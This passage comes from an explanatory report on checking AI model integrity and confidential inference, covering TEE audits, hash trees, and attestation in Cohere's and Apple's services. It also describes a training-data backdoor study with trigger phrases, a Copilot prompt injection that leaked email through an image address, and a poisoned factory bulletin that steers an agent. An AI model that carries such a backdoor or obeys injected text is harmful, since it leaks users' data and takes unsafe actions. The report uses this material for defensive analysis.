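- In two steps, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61. Adding 0.0055 gives 5.6155, which rounds to 5.62.
- In one step, 5.6088 + 0.0055 = 5.6143, which rounds to 5.61.

A quantisation program does many such calculations to choose a scale for each block of weights, so a tiny difference can change the bytes in the file. A legitimate copy can then fail the comparison, and the contractor can't tell it from one that has been tampered with.

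Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose makers had disclosed more than most. The published descriptions alone were enough to rebuild one file. With the right rounding setting and the exact number format of each part of the model, seven of the eight matched on an Intel-type processor. One compiler setting also made the results of a current version identical across the two kinds of processor they tested, with no measurable loss of quality. The missing records are therefore small, and makers of quantised copies could start publishing them now.

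Another way to check the conversion is to quantise the model inside a TEE, which then signs the hashes of the original and the quantised copy, so nobody has to reproduce the file bit for bit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) includes this as an optional first step in a system for testing models.

### How the model performed in a test

A publisher could test one model and ship another, cheaper one under the same name. An outside auditor could run the test instead, but the publisher may not want to hand over its weights. The auditor may also want to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by running the test in a TEE that neither side can look into.

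1. The publisher and the auditor check the TEE's attestation report. Using a temporary key from the TEE, as in the Azure format, the publisher sends it the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
2. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the attestation.
3. The TEE signs a statement and publishes it in a public log:

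signature over (hash of model, hash of test, result)

The contractor hashes the model it received and looks for the same hash in the statement. If the publisher shipped a different model, the hashes won't match.

The signed data has to include the result. It does in the paper's description, but the pseudocode in the appendix signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. A literal implementation of the pseudocode would let someone attach a false score to a genuine attestation.

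The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. These have no GPU and limited memory, so Schnabl and colleagues used a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (prompts that may provoke toxic replies).

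| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Same number of cores, no enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself made little difference to the scores. With 500 questions, a gap of 1.2 percentage points on MMLU could easily be due to chance. The larger gap to the GPU version comes from the 4-bit weights and a shorter input limit.

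The enclave prototype costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives a lower figure, 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). Schnabl and colleagues expect a factor of about five with a GPU that supports confidential computing. The small slowdown in NVIDIA's B300 tests suggests the real figure could be much lower.

The contractor still has to trust Amazon's hardware and an auditor whose questions it can't see. It should also ask for a score for the exact file it plans to run. In Schnabl and colleagues' results, the 4-bit copy and the full model differ by 7.5 points on MMLU, although they argue that a test of the copy is a valid approximation for the full model.

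### Loading the approved weights

Once the contractor has chosen a model, the hospital's server has to load those weights and no others. The weights usually arrive after launch, so the attestation report doesn't cover them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models in TEEs, solves this with a hash tree.

Tinfoil puts the model's files into a read-only disk volume and divides it into blocks of 4 kilobytes. It hashes each block, packs the hashes into new blocks of 128, hashes those, and continues until only one block is left. The hash of that last block is the root hash. It is 32 bytes long and depends on every bit in the volume. For a 140 GB model, the tree would look like this:

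| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights and other model files | 34.2 million |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 |
| Second level | 2,087 |
| Third level | 17 |
| Top | 1 |

The attestation report must then cover the root hash. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the root hash goes into a configuration file, and that file's hash goes into the startup options of the operating system kernel, which the processor measures at launch. The report therefore ties the machine to particular weights before the machine has read any of them.

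When the program that runs the model reads a block, a part of Linux called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the hash tree, up to the root. If any hash doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data. A signature check alone would be weaker, because a malicious host could supply the genuine files during the check and different ones afterwards.

The tree adds about 0.8% to the disk space used. Loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80% longer, but after that the model runs at full speed because the weights are in GPU memory. dm-verity's protection also ends once the weights are loaded, so it wouldn't detect the attack that Eclypsium demonstrated on weights in memory.

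For a public model, the contractor can download the same version from Hugging Face, build the volume with Tinfoil's open-source tool and compare the root hashes. The root hash covers a whole disk volume, so it won't match the hashes in the publisher's signed manifest or in an audit statement. The contractor should check the signature and the audit first, build the volume from the files they cover, and then approve its root hash.

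An automated build on GitHub produces Tinfoil's expected measurements, signs them and enters them in Sigstore's public log. Under Microsoft's rule, the contractor would also want evidence from GitHub's build machine. Tinfoil instead offers a reproducible build of its virtual machine image, which the contractor can repeat.

### Behaviour that someone planted in training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain trigger phrase. Even an honest publisher can release a model with a backdoor, because publishers train large models on text from the public web, where an attacker can put documents.

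Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

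The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the data for the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model still refused harmful requests unless they included the trigger.

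None of the contractor's evidence would reveal such a backdoor. The signature would be valid, because the publisher meant to release these weights, and the hash tree would only ensure that the hospital's server loaded them unchanged, including the backdoor. A complete build record would include the poisoned documents, but only as 250 hashes among millions. If the training set had 260 million documents and an auditor read 10,000 of them at random, the chance of seeing even one poisoned document would be about 1% (10,000 × 250 / 260 million ≈ 0.0096). A test with 500 prompts would also miss the backdoor unless one of them contained the trigger.

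The experiments tested only gibberish output, which is simple to plant and easy to notice, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The leading models are far larger. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The results show that a bigger training set didn't dilute the attack at these sizes, but not that 250 documents could make a leading model give subtly wrong medical advice.

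Quantisation can hide planted behaviour in another way. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared weights that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after quantisation, with a success rate of 88.7%. Liu and Tsai point out that repeating the conversion would not reveal this attack, because the person who made the copy did nothing wrong and the files would match. Testing the original could also miss it, which is another reason to test the quantised file.

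The records become more useful once someone discovers an attack. If a researcher found the 250 documents a year later, publishers with complete build records could identify which of their models were trained on them. The contractor could then compare those models' hashes with the ones it had approved and tell the hospital the same day whether its server was running an affected model.

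## Cohere and Apple: checking a hosted service before sending data

Suppose a clinic wants the same kind of patient summaries as the hospital but has no machine room. Its rules allow it to send records to an outside service if nobody there can read them. The clinic has no weights to protect, but it releases more data with every request. It therefore needs a check that covers each connection, whereas a publisher can check a server once before handing over a key.

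Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells such a service to businesses, whose engineers can study the evidence. Apple runs one for the owners of its phones, tablets and computers, most of whom have never heard of attestation.

### From start-up to an encrypted request

Cohere's Model Vault gives each customer its own deployment of a model. Cohere launched an encrypted version on 16 September 2026, as Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. The encrypted version uses a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, every model runs on a single NVIDIA H100, so no data crosses the unencrypted links between H100s. The supported models include some of Cohere's own and open ones such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

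Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* explains that every request to an encrypted vault has to pass through the Cohere OHTTP proxy, a program that the customer runs on its own machine. OHTTP (Oblivious HTTP) is a protocol that encrypts each web request to its final recipient, so the servers in between can forward the request without reading it. The clinic's existing software sends an ordinary request to the proxy, which encrypts it and sends it on.

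1. The virtual machine starts, and the platform measures its firmware, kernel, configuration and inference program. The GPU starts in confidential mode.
2. The virtual machine creates an OHTTP key pair. It keeps the private key in protected memory and ties the public key to its evidence.
3. The proxy fetches the public key, along with either the raw evidence or a signed result from Intel.
4. The proxy checks that this material is genuine and recent, that the measurements match the approved policy, and that the public key belongs to the machine that produced the evidence.
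5. The proxy encrypts the clinic's request with the public key and sends it to Cohere's load balancer, which distributes requests among machines.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the response. The proxy decrypts it for the clinic.

If any check in step 4 fails, the proxy refuses the connection and the patient's record never leaves the clinic. The cause could be an attack, such as someone replaying an old report, or a mistake, such as a software update that nobody added to the policy. Either way, the doctors get no summary. The clinic should decide in advance how they will work without one, because staff who can't use the service may be tempted to paste the record into a less secure one.

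Cohere also offers a hosted copy of the proxy for demonstrations. A customer who used it would send readable data to Cohere, which the proxy is meant to prevent. Cohere leaves this option off by default and warns that it requires customers to trust the company.

Cohere's director of serving inference told Kerner that no one, including Cohere, "can see or access any customer data". This is true of prompts and responses if the protections work, but Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists the model's name, the timing of requests and the volume of data as still visible. If the clinic sent one request per patient, Cohere could count how many patients the clinic saw each hour.

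### Binding the evidence to the connection

A dishonest host could try to intercept requests between the proxy and the virtual machine. It would pass on the machine's genuine evidence but substitute its own public key for the machine's, then decrypt, copy and forward each request. Attestation alone wouldn't reveal this, because the evidence describes a real machine running approved software.

Step 2 prevents the attack. The processor signs its report together with a small data field that the virtual machine can fill in, and Cohere uses this field for the key. In simplified form, the proxy accepts a public key K only if

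data field in the signed report = hash(K)

Let A be the virtual machine's public key and B the host's.

| What the host sends | What the proxy finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine report, key A | The field matches the key | The proxy encrypts with A, and the host can't decrypt |
| Genuine report, key B | The field contains hash(A), not hash(B) | The proxy refuses |
| Report edited to contain hash(B), key B | The processor's signature is no longer valid | The proxy refuses |

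The temporary key in the Azure format works on the same principle but delivers a single secret, whereas Cohere's key protects all the traffic until the virtual machine replaces it. Kerner found it unclear whether Cohere verifies a machine once at startup or for every request. In practice, the proxy repeats the check whenever it refreshes the key, so several requests can rely on one check. With the Python version of the proxy, each response also includes an attestation certificate that the clinic's software can examine.

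The binding is more complicated when a vault has several virtual machines. Any of them may have to answer a request, so they all need the same private key. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* explains that a machine shares its OHTTP keys only with others that have passed attestation. The machine that reads a patient's record may therefore not be the one whose evidence the proxy checked. In that case, the clinic relies on software on the machine the proxy checked to have verified the other machine properly. This is reasonable because the approved measurements cover that software, but an attacker who forged the evidence for one machine could join the group, receive the shared key and read requests meant for all the others.

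The Model Vault website shows a green shield next to each encrypted model. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to rely on the shield, because nothing ties it to their own connection. A compromised website could show a green shield for any machine.

### AMD and Intel machines

According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the proxy follows the background-check model for AMD machines and the passport model for Intel machines.

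On an AMD machine, the proxy is the verifier. It sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks the processor's report against AMD's certificates. For the GPU, it relies on NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and signs a verdict. The proxy then applies the policy to that verdict.

The processor's report doesn't directly contain a hash of the inference program. Cohere's AMD machines run in Microsoft Azure, and the evidence reaches the program through several links:

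1. The AMD processor signs a hash of the paravisor, a layer of Azure firmware that sits beneath the guest operating system and runs a virtual TPM for it.
2. The same report identifies the virtual TPM's keys.
3. The virtual TPM signs its boot registers, which cover the kernel and its startup options.
4. Those options include the root hash of the read-only file system, and another register covers the rules on which containers may run.

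On these machines the report's data field is already used for the virtual TPM's keys, so the OHTTP key presumably depends on the TPM's signature too. If the paravisor misreported the registers, none of the later links could be trusted. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the cloud provider among the parties customers don't have to trust. It also acknowledges that some of the cloud platform's firmware and virtual devices are closed source. If the paravisor is among them, the clinic can confirm which version is running but not what it does.

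On an Intel machine, the virtual machine sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, which issues a signed token only if the evidence satisfies the rules that the policy marks as required. One token can cover several TEEs, and it expires after a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the expiry time, the policy and the key, but it doesn't send its own nonce, so a thief could replay the token until it expires. As with the Azure result, the thief would still lack the private key.

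| | AMD machine | Intel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the processor's evidence | The proxy on the customer's machine | Intel Trust Authority |
| Who judges the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA's service, then the proxy | NVIDIA's service, then Intel |
| Whose chips and firmware the customer trusts | AMD, NVIDIA and Azure's paravisor | Intel, NVIDIA and any closed firmware from the cloud platform |
| What shows that the evidence is recent | The proxy's own nonce | The token's short lifetime |
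| Who writes the approved policy | Cohere | Cohere |
| What the customer can show an auditor | A record that only the proxy has signed | A token that Intel has signed |

With an Intel machine, the same company makes the processor and judges the evidence from it. Intel offers an extra check called Faithful Verification, in which a customer submits a token and receives proof that the programs that issued it were running unmodified in Intel's SGX enclaves. This protects against a rogue administrator at the attestation service. It doesn't protect against Intel itself, because the proof depends on Intel's keys. (MITRE's framework, covered later, sorts verification services by who runs them.)

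The AMD procedure looks stronger for deciding whether to send a record, because it involves one fewer outside service and a fresh challenge. The Intel token is better for proving afterwards what happened. Cohere's *Compliance* explains that the proxy signs its AMD result with a temporary key that exists only inside the proxy, so a third party can't verify the result later. If a regulator asked the clinic a year later which software had handled a patient's record, the regulator would have to take the clinic's word for it. Saving the original reports with AMD's and NVIDIA's signatures would largely solve this.

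### Where the approved policy comes from

The proxy compares the measurements with an "approved" policy written by Cohere, not the clinic. Cohere builds the software, records the resulting measurements and publishes them as a policy in a public repository called Integritee. Cohere's release process signs each policy with Sigstore, which enters the signature in a public log called Rekor.

The proxy downloads policies from GitHub and installs only those with valid signatures. An intruder at GitHub could block updates but couldn't substitute a policy. For AMD machines, the clinic can also hash the policy files in the public release and compare them with the hashes in the proxy's result. For Intel machines, Cohere registers the policy with Intel, and the token contains the policy's name and hash. The clinic should compare that hash with the public release too. Otherwise, it learns only that the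 machine satisfied some policy Cohere had registered.

Customers don't have to trust Cohere's administrators, who can't open the virtual machine, but they do have to trust Cohere to write the policy. Cohere overlooks this when it lists itself among the parties that customers don't have to trust. If Cohere released a version with leftover debug logging, as the hospital's publisher might, the release process would sign a policy for it, the proxy would install the policy, and the clinic's requests would continue without an error.

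The same gap matters for legal orders. Cohere argues that it couldn't hand over a customer's prompts even if ordered to, because it has no readable copy. A government could instead order the company to release software that keeps copies. Anyone watching the repository would then see a new signed policy, but might not know the reason for it.

Cohere advises customers to pin the version of the proxy so that it changes only when they choose. A clinic that wanted a real say in what counts as approved would need the same control over policies. It could then keep the old policy until someone had examined the new software, but its service would stop whenever Cohere updated the vault before the clinic adopted the new policy.

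### Whether customers can read the serving software

Holding back a policy is useful only if someone can find out what the new software does. Cohere has made conflicting statements about this. Its documentation describes the vault image, the container rules and the serving workload as open source and reproducibly built. But on launch day, Kerner reported that Cohere was still planning to publish the full serving stack so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or leak data.

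Cohere has public versions of three confidential-computing tools on GitHub, all adapted from other open-source projects. One collects evidence inside the virtual machine, one starts pods on cloud machines, and one, called TNG, sets up encrypted connections. The proxy's container is named "tng-ingress", so the proxy is probably based on TNG. None of the three is the inference server, the program that reads every prompt. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Cohere has published the full serving stack. The clinic should ask Cohere for the inference server's source code and build instructions, have someone rebuild it, and check the result against the policy. Until that succeeds, the clinic should treat the serving software as code it can't inspect.

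Small details can make a rebuild fail. In May 2026, the developer alhassankhedr-cohere (2026) proposed *ci*, a change to a public Cohere repository that would build the virtual machine's image from source and publish a provenance record. The team had previously patched a ready-made NVIDIA image. An automated reviewer noticed that the record named a branch of the source code instead of the exact version used. Developers keep adding to a branch, so an outsider who followed the record a month later could get a different image and wrongly suspect tampering. Another automated review warned that the build ran downloaded programs without checking their hashes. The proposal predates the launch, so these problems may not affect the vault that customers use now.

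### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) introduced a system of the same name (PCC) for requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple promised that only the user would have access to the data. Apple's customers can't hire someone to rebuild an image, as a clinic can, and Apple designed PCC so that outside researchers do that work instead.

The phone does the same job as Cohere's proxy. According to Apple's announcement, which a ComputerBase forum member reproduced, the central rule is that the phone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log.

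1. The phone compares each server's measurements with the releases in the log. Servers 1 and 2 match. Server 3 doesn't.
2. It encrypts the request with a key.
3. It "wraps" that key, which means encrypting it, once with server 1's public key and once with server 2's.
4. Server 1 or 2 unwraps the key, decrypts the request and runs the model.

If Apple's network sent the request to server 3 by mistake, server 3 could not open any of the wrapped keys. Wrapping also saves work, because the phone encrypts the long request once and only the short key several times. Apple adds that the servers refuse to load unauthorised code, so the measurements cover all the code on a server.

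Willison (2024) singles out Apple's commitment to publish the software image of every production build. In October 2024 Apple released the tools for examining these images, after giving auditors and some researchers early access, as AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reported. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists what anyone with a suitable Mac can do:

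- list the releases and download their compiled programs
- check that the log is consistent
- start a release in a virtual machine and run demonstration models on it
- change the software and attach a debugger

The ordinary programs in this virtual machine are identical to those on a real server, but Apple had to adapt the kernel and the startup process. So a researcher who finds that a program stores prompts has learned something about the real service, while a test of the kernel is less conclusive. Apple's security guide also documents what the evidence contains and the protocol for querying the log, according to the table of contents that ConductAtlas tracks. Researchers could use this to write their own checking program and compare its results with the phone's.

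Researchers can't use a Mac to see how Apple prepares its real servers. Apple (2026) addresses this part of the system in a SOC 3 report, a type of public report on a company's internal controls, for May 2025 to April 2026. In it, Apple's management makes an assertion about the controls over the PCC "provisioning system", judged by criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. This is useful because a phone can't check how a server got its keys. But the report covers procedures over a past period, so it gives a user no evidence about the server handling today's request.

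In the 2024 design, Apple supplies the phone, the server, the server's software and the log, so its users lack the safeguard that separate chip makers and cloud operators provide. Running requests on another company's chips would bring in a second manufacturer, but users would also have to trust that manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the phone would need reference values for them. Using another company's model on Apple's servers would change less, because the weights affect what the answers contain and the measured software around them controls where the data goes.

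### What a public log adds

An iPhone owner can't tell from a hash whether software is safe. A signature from Apple wouldn't help much, because Apple could sign a special version for one person's requests without anyone else seeing it. The log makes such a targeted attack much harder to hide. If the phone accepts only software in the log, Apple has to list the special version publicly, where researchers can download it.

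The phone doesn't need to download the whole log to check an entry. Logs of this kind are usually hash trees, like the one Tinfoil uses for model files. Take a log with eight releases whose hashes are h1 to h8. The log's operator hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and ends up with a single root hash. To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three values: h4, the combined hash h12, and the combined hash h5678. The phone calculates h3 itself and checks that

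root = hash(hash(h12, hash(h3, h4)), h5678)

For a log with a million entries, the proof would need only 20 such values, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, the values take up 640 bytes.

The operator also has to show that it hasn't removed or rewritten old entries. Otherwise Apple could list a malicious release for an hour and then delete it. When the log grows, the operator can prove that the new root still covers everything under the old one. This is the consistency check in Apple's research tools.

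A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the target's phone and one for researchers, each consistent with itself. To guard against this, many people need to compare the root hashes they receive. Apple also writes the software on the phone that checks the log, so a user has to trust that an update hasn't weakened the check. Cohere's customers have a similar problem with the proxy, but Cohere describes the proxy's source code as open, and customers can decide when to update the proxy.

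| | Cohere's vault | Apple's PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reference values | Cohere, in signed policies | Apple, in published releases |
| What decides whether to send a request | The proxy | The phone |
| Who can examine the software first | The customer's engineers or auditor, as far as Cohere has published it | Outside researchers |
| What the customer can do about a suspicious release | Stop sending data, or ask Cohere to explain it | Stop using the cloud features |

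In both cases a program decides immediately whether to send the data, since nobody could approve every request by hand. A business can require its own review before it uses a new version, but a phone owner depends on strangers who may not have inspected it. Under either log, software can go into use before anyone has looked at it. If researchers took five days to find a hidden logging function, users would already have sent it five days of requests, which the log couldn't retrieve.

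### Unchanged code can still be harmful

The hospital's worry about its publisher's image applies to both services, because attestation proves that code is unchanged, not that it is harmless. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, illustrates this distinction with a car that someone wants to stop at stop signs. A developer writes a program to make it do so. Proof that the car ran the program doesn't help if the developer got the program wrong.

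When a customer turns on Cohere's "Zero Data Retention" setting, Cohere processes prompts without keeping them. Only someone who reads the code can confirm that the service discards each prompt.

A measured program can also misbehave because of a file it opens. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points to the security company's own attacks on pickle, a common Python format for saving models. Pickle files can contain instructions as well as data, and in one attack a malicious file swaps the model's weights while the model is loading. Apple's rule against unauthorised code should make this harder, but the measurements still have to cover the model's files.

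Published code with a reproducible build is again the strongest reply. A compiled program is a weaker substitute, because researchers have to reverse-engineer it. Trail of Bits relayed the cryptographer Matthew Green's concern that it was unclear how much machine-learning code Apple would release. A few months later, Apple's research tools partly addressed this concern by letting outsiders run inference on demonstration models.

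Audits suit customers who can't read code themselves. An audit covers only one version of the code, but the clinic can see from a log when a newer version exists.

The clinic can't fall back on a firewall as the hospital could, because Cohere and its cloud provider control the network around the vault. It therefore depends much more on someone having inspected the software, and Cohere's unfinished publication matters more to it than the choice between AMD and Intel. Meanwhile, the clinic can remove names, addresses and dates of birth before a record reaches the proxy, so that any medical details in a hidden log would be much harder to connect to a patient.

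## Microsoft's edge design and a logged agent service: tools, retrieval data and actions

Software inspected line by line can still leak data if it includes a language model, because the model may follow instructions in the text it reads. *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, describes a case in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question, followed the instructions, and put text from a sensitive email into the web address of an image. When the user's browser loaded the image, it sent that text out with the request. No component had malfunctioned; the mail system had authenticated the email, the search had filtered its results, and the tools had checked permissions. Microsoft has since fixed the problem.

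This attack is a prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as data contains instructions. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling treats the step that assembles the prompt, including any retrieved documents, as a security boundary. The company's September 2026 design for edge AI assumes that some injections will succeed. It therefore calls for evidence about what the model reads and also limits what the model can do.

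### Evidence for tools, agents and documents

Besides the weights, Microsoft wants evidence for three kinds of artifact:

- A tool descriptor explains to the model what a tool does and what inputs it needs.
- An agent definition sets the model's task, its standing instructions and the tools it can call.
- A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents that the model can draw on.

A small edit to any of them can change what an approved model does. If an attacker changed the description of a "delete record" tool to "look up a record", a model calling the tool to look up a record would delete that record.

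Each artifact should come with evidence of its origin, its build process and its inputs, and Microsoft's rule about build systems applies here too. Tool descriptors and agent definitions rarely change, so a list of approved hashes would work for them. A retrieval index changes whenever someone adds a document. The customer could have an approved program rebuild and sign the index after each batch, but that signature would show only how the program built the index. It wouldn't show that the documents are correct. Microsoft makes the same point about signatures on data, which prove where a document came from but not that it is safe for a model to interpret. (MITRE's framework, covered later, includes checks on retrieval sources and guardrail files.)

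### Release as a renewable lease

A machine can change after it passes a check, so Microsoft treats each release as a renewable lease that expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state.

Suppose a factory's server receives a database credential at 9:00 that lasts an hour. At 9:40 a technician edits the agent definition. At 10:00 the server has to present new evidence to renew the credential, but the definition's hash no longer matches, so the credential lapses. Access ends because the machine changed, even if nobody noticed the change, whereas the Weight Custody Manifest also lets a publisher decide to withdraw access.

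Boot measurements wouldn't show the edit, so a trusted program on the server has to hash the definition again at each renewal. Expiry also works better for credentials, which a database can refuse, than for data the machine has already copied.

Microsoft also ties each credential to an approved runtime and a limited set of actions. If the factory's assistant used an ordinary database password, anyone who stole it could log in from anywhere and download the whole database. A safer credential would work only with a private key in the approved machine's protected memory, and only for opening work orders. An intruder inside that machine could still open false work orders until the lease ran out, but couldn't download the database.

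Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that an agent start with no permissions and receive them for one task at a time. Each agent also needs an identity separate from its user's, so that an investigator can tell whether the agent or the user acted, and an administrator can block the agent without locking out anyone else.

### A mediator outside the model

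In the edge design, "model output should recommend actions, not authorize them". A mediator, a fixed program outside the model, decides whether to authorize each action. It accepts only listed actions, restricts their arguments and frequency, and releases a credential only for an action it has approved. A document may influence the model's recommendations, but it can't change the mediator's rules. The mediator and its credentials also need protection and attestation, because an intruder who could edit the rules wouldn't need to manipulate the model.

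Microsoft's post describes a pattern and reports no deployment or test of it, though some of the parts are available as products. In November, Microsoft (2026) made confidential virtual machines on AMD processors generally available on Azure Local, its platform for customers' own hardware. The same announcement covered software for running models and searching documents there. Its guardrails, still in preview, use a model that the customer chooses, so they can't serve as the mediator, which must not be another model.

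### A poisoned bulletin at a factory

Suppose a factory runs a maintenance assistant on its own server. The assistant reads the sensors on pump 7, looks up the manufacturer's bulletins, raises work orders, orders parts and adjusts the pump's speed. An attacker takes over an account at the manufacturer and adds a false bulletin, which the manufacturer's system signs and sends out as usual. According to the bulletin, the pump runs best at 3,600 rpm, its vibration alarm should be off, inspections can wait two more weeks, and seal S-204 has replaced S-240.

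| Check at the factory | Result | Why it can't detect the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of hardware, firmware and runtime | Pass | Nobody changed the server |
| Hash of the weights | Pass | The model is the approved one |
| Hashes of the tool descriptors and agent definition | Pass | The attacker didn't touch them |
| Signature on the bulletin | Pass | The manufacturer's system really signed it |
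| Signature on the retrieval index | Pass | The approved program built it from signed documents |
| Lease renewal | Pass | Every measurement still matches |

The model reads the bulletin and proposes four actions.

| Proposed action | Mediator's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the vibration alarm | Not on the list of permitted actions | Refused |
| Set the speed to 3,600 rpm | 1,200 to 3,000 rpm only | Refused |
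| Order seal S-204 | Any part in the catalogue, up to £500 | Allowed, although the seal doesn't fit |
| Postpone the inspection by two weeks | Up to 30 days | Allowed, although the pump may fail first |

Ordering parts and moving inspections are the assistant's job, so a mediator that refused all such requests would make the assistant useless. A more careful attacker would also have asked for 2,900 rpm, which the rule permits.

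Microsoft acknowledges that a permitted action can be unsafe. For irreversible or high-consequence actions, it wants independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour. The factory could require an engineer to confirm every postponed inspection, and it could wire a vibration switch to the motor to stop the pump regardless of what the software does. Microsoft's guidance on agents adds that code must determine when a person reviews an action. If the model determined this, a bulletin that led it to postpone an inspection could also lead it to do so without requesting review.

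### Tests of fixed rules

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested increasingly strict mediators. They gave two small open models 13 tasks in which a file, email or web page contained an attacker's instruction. They ran 156 attacks on each combination of model and defence.

| Mediator | Successful attacks, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Successful attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
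|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Only what the current task needs, plus limits on confidential data | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest mediator, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, so the improvement came from the mediator. All the attacks that got through were on one task, in which the model wrote a false pressure report to a file it had permission to write. If each task had an equal share of the 156 attacks, the larger model's 7.7% attack success rate means all 12 attempts at this task succeeded. Checking arguments more carefully wouldn't help, because the false report went to the right place in the right format.

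For the larger model, a defence without a mediator did even better, stopping all 156 attacks. It marked untrusted text and had the same model screen that text for attacks. However, the attacks were fixed texts, and an attacker who knew about the screening could rewrite them. The mediator's limit, by contrast, holds even if the model follows every instruction from the attacker. In a simulation of that case, the strictest mediator let through 23% of attacks, none of them severe.

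The evidence on human approval comes only from simulation. When a person reviewed actions that followed untrusted text, average harm behind the strictest mediator fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. Human review without a mediator failed completely, because the attacker could keep asking. For instance, a reviewer who missed 10% of bad requests would let through at least one of 20 about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). Limiting the attacker to one request per episode reduced severe actions from 100% to 17%.

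A mediator can also compare a proposed action with independent evidence. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, did this for maintenance assistants. Their program uses sensor data to estimate how many operating cycles a machine has left, with a margin of 27.9 cycles either way. It then derives its own decision:

- If the top of the range is below 25, maintain the machine now.
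- If the bottom is above 60, do nothing.
- Otherwise, inspect it.

For an estimate of 70 cycles, the range is 42.1 to 97.9, so the program's expected action is an inspection. If a poisoned document leads the model to propose immediate maintenance, the program rejects the proposal. The model can try once more before the case goes to a person.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on simulated jet-engine data with a 14-billion-parameter model. The "source check" in the table tracks which arguments came from retrieved text.

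| Defence | Text attack on urgency | Text attack on part, technician or date | False sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prompt only | 29% | 18% | 54% |
| Source check | 29% | 0% | 54% |
| Urgency check | 0% | 18% | 88% |
| Urgency and sensor checks | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| All three checks | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The 0% for urgency is less impressive than it looks because, as Arunkumar and colleagues point out, the program refuses exactly what the test counts as a successful attack. When sensor readings were false, the urgency check alone made results worse by forcing the model to follow a decision based on them. The sensor check looks for physically impossible changes, such as an increase in a worn machine's remaining life. An idealised attacker who shifted the readings gradually could still cause false alarms for 64% of the readings from healthy engines.

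At the factory, the urgency check would block an attempt to skip an inspection that the sensor readings warranted, but it wouldn't detect the wrong seal. The source check could send the seal order to a person. It escalated no ordinary requests in the test, but a real assistant that takes most of its part numbers from manuals might trigger it constantly. A catalogue of which seal fits each pump, kept separately from the bulletins, would be a simpler safeguard.

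### When the site is disconnected

If the manufacturer discovers the false bulletin on Monday and revokes it, a connected factory can remove it within minutes, but a remote mine with no connection until Friday will keep using it for four days.

Microsoft warns that disconnected sites can't rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation, so they have to verify and enforce locally. A verifier at the mine can still issue nonces, compare hashes with stored reference values and refuse an altered machine, but it can't receive notice of a flaw found in a version it has already approved. Local leases could therefore renew indefinitely on outdated information.

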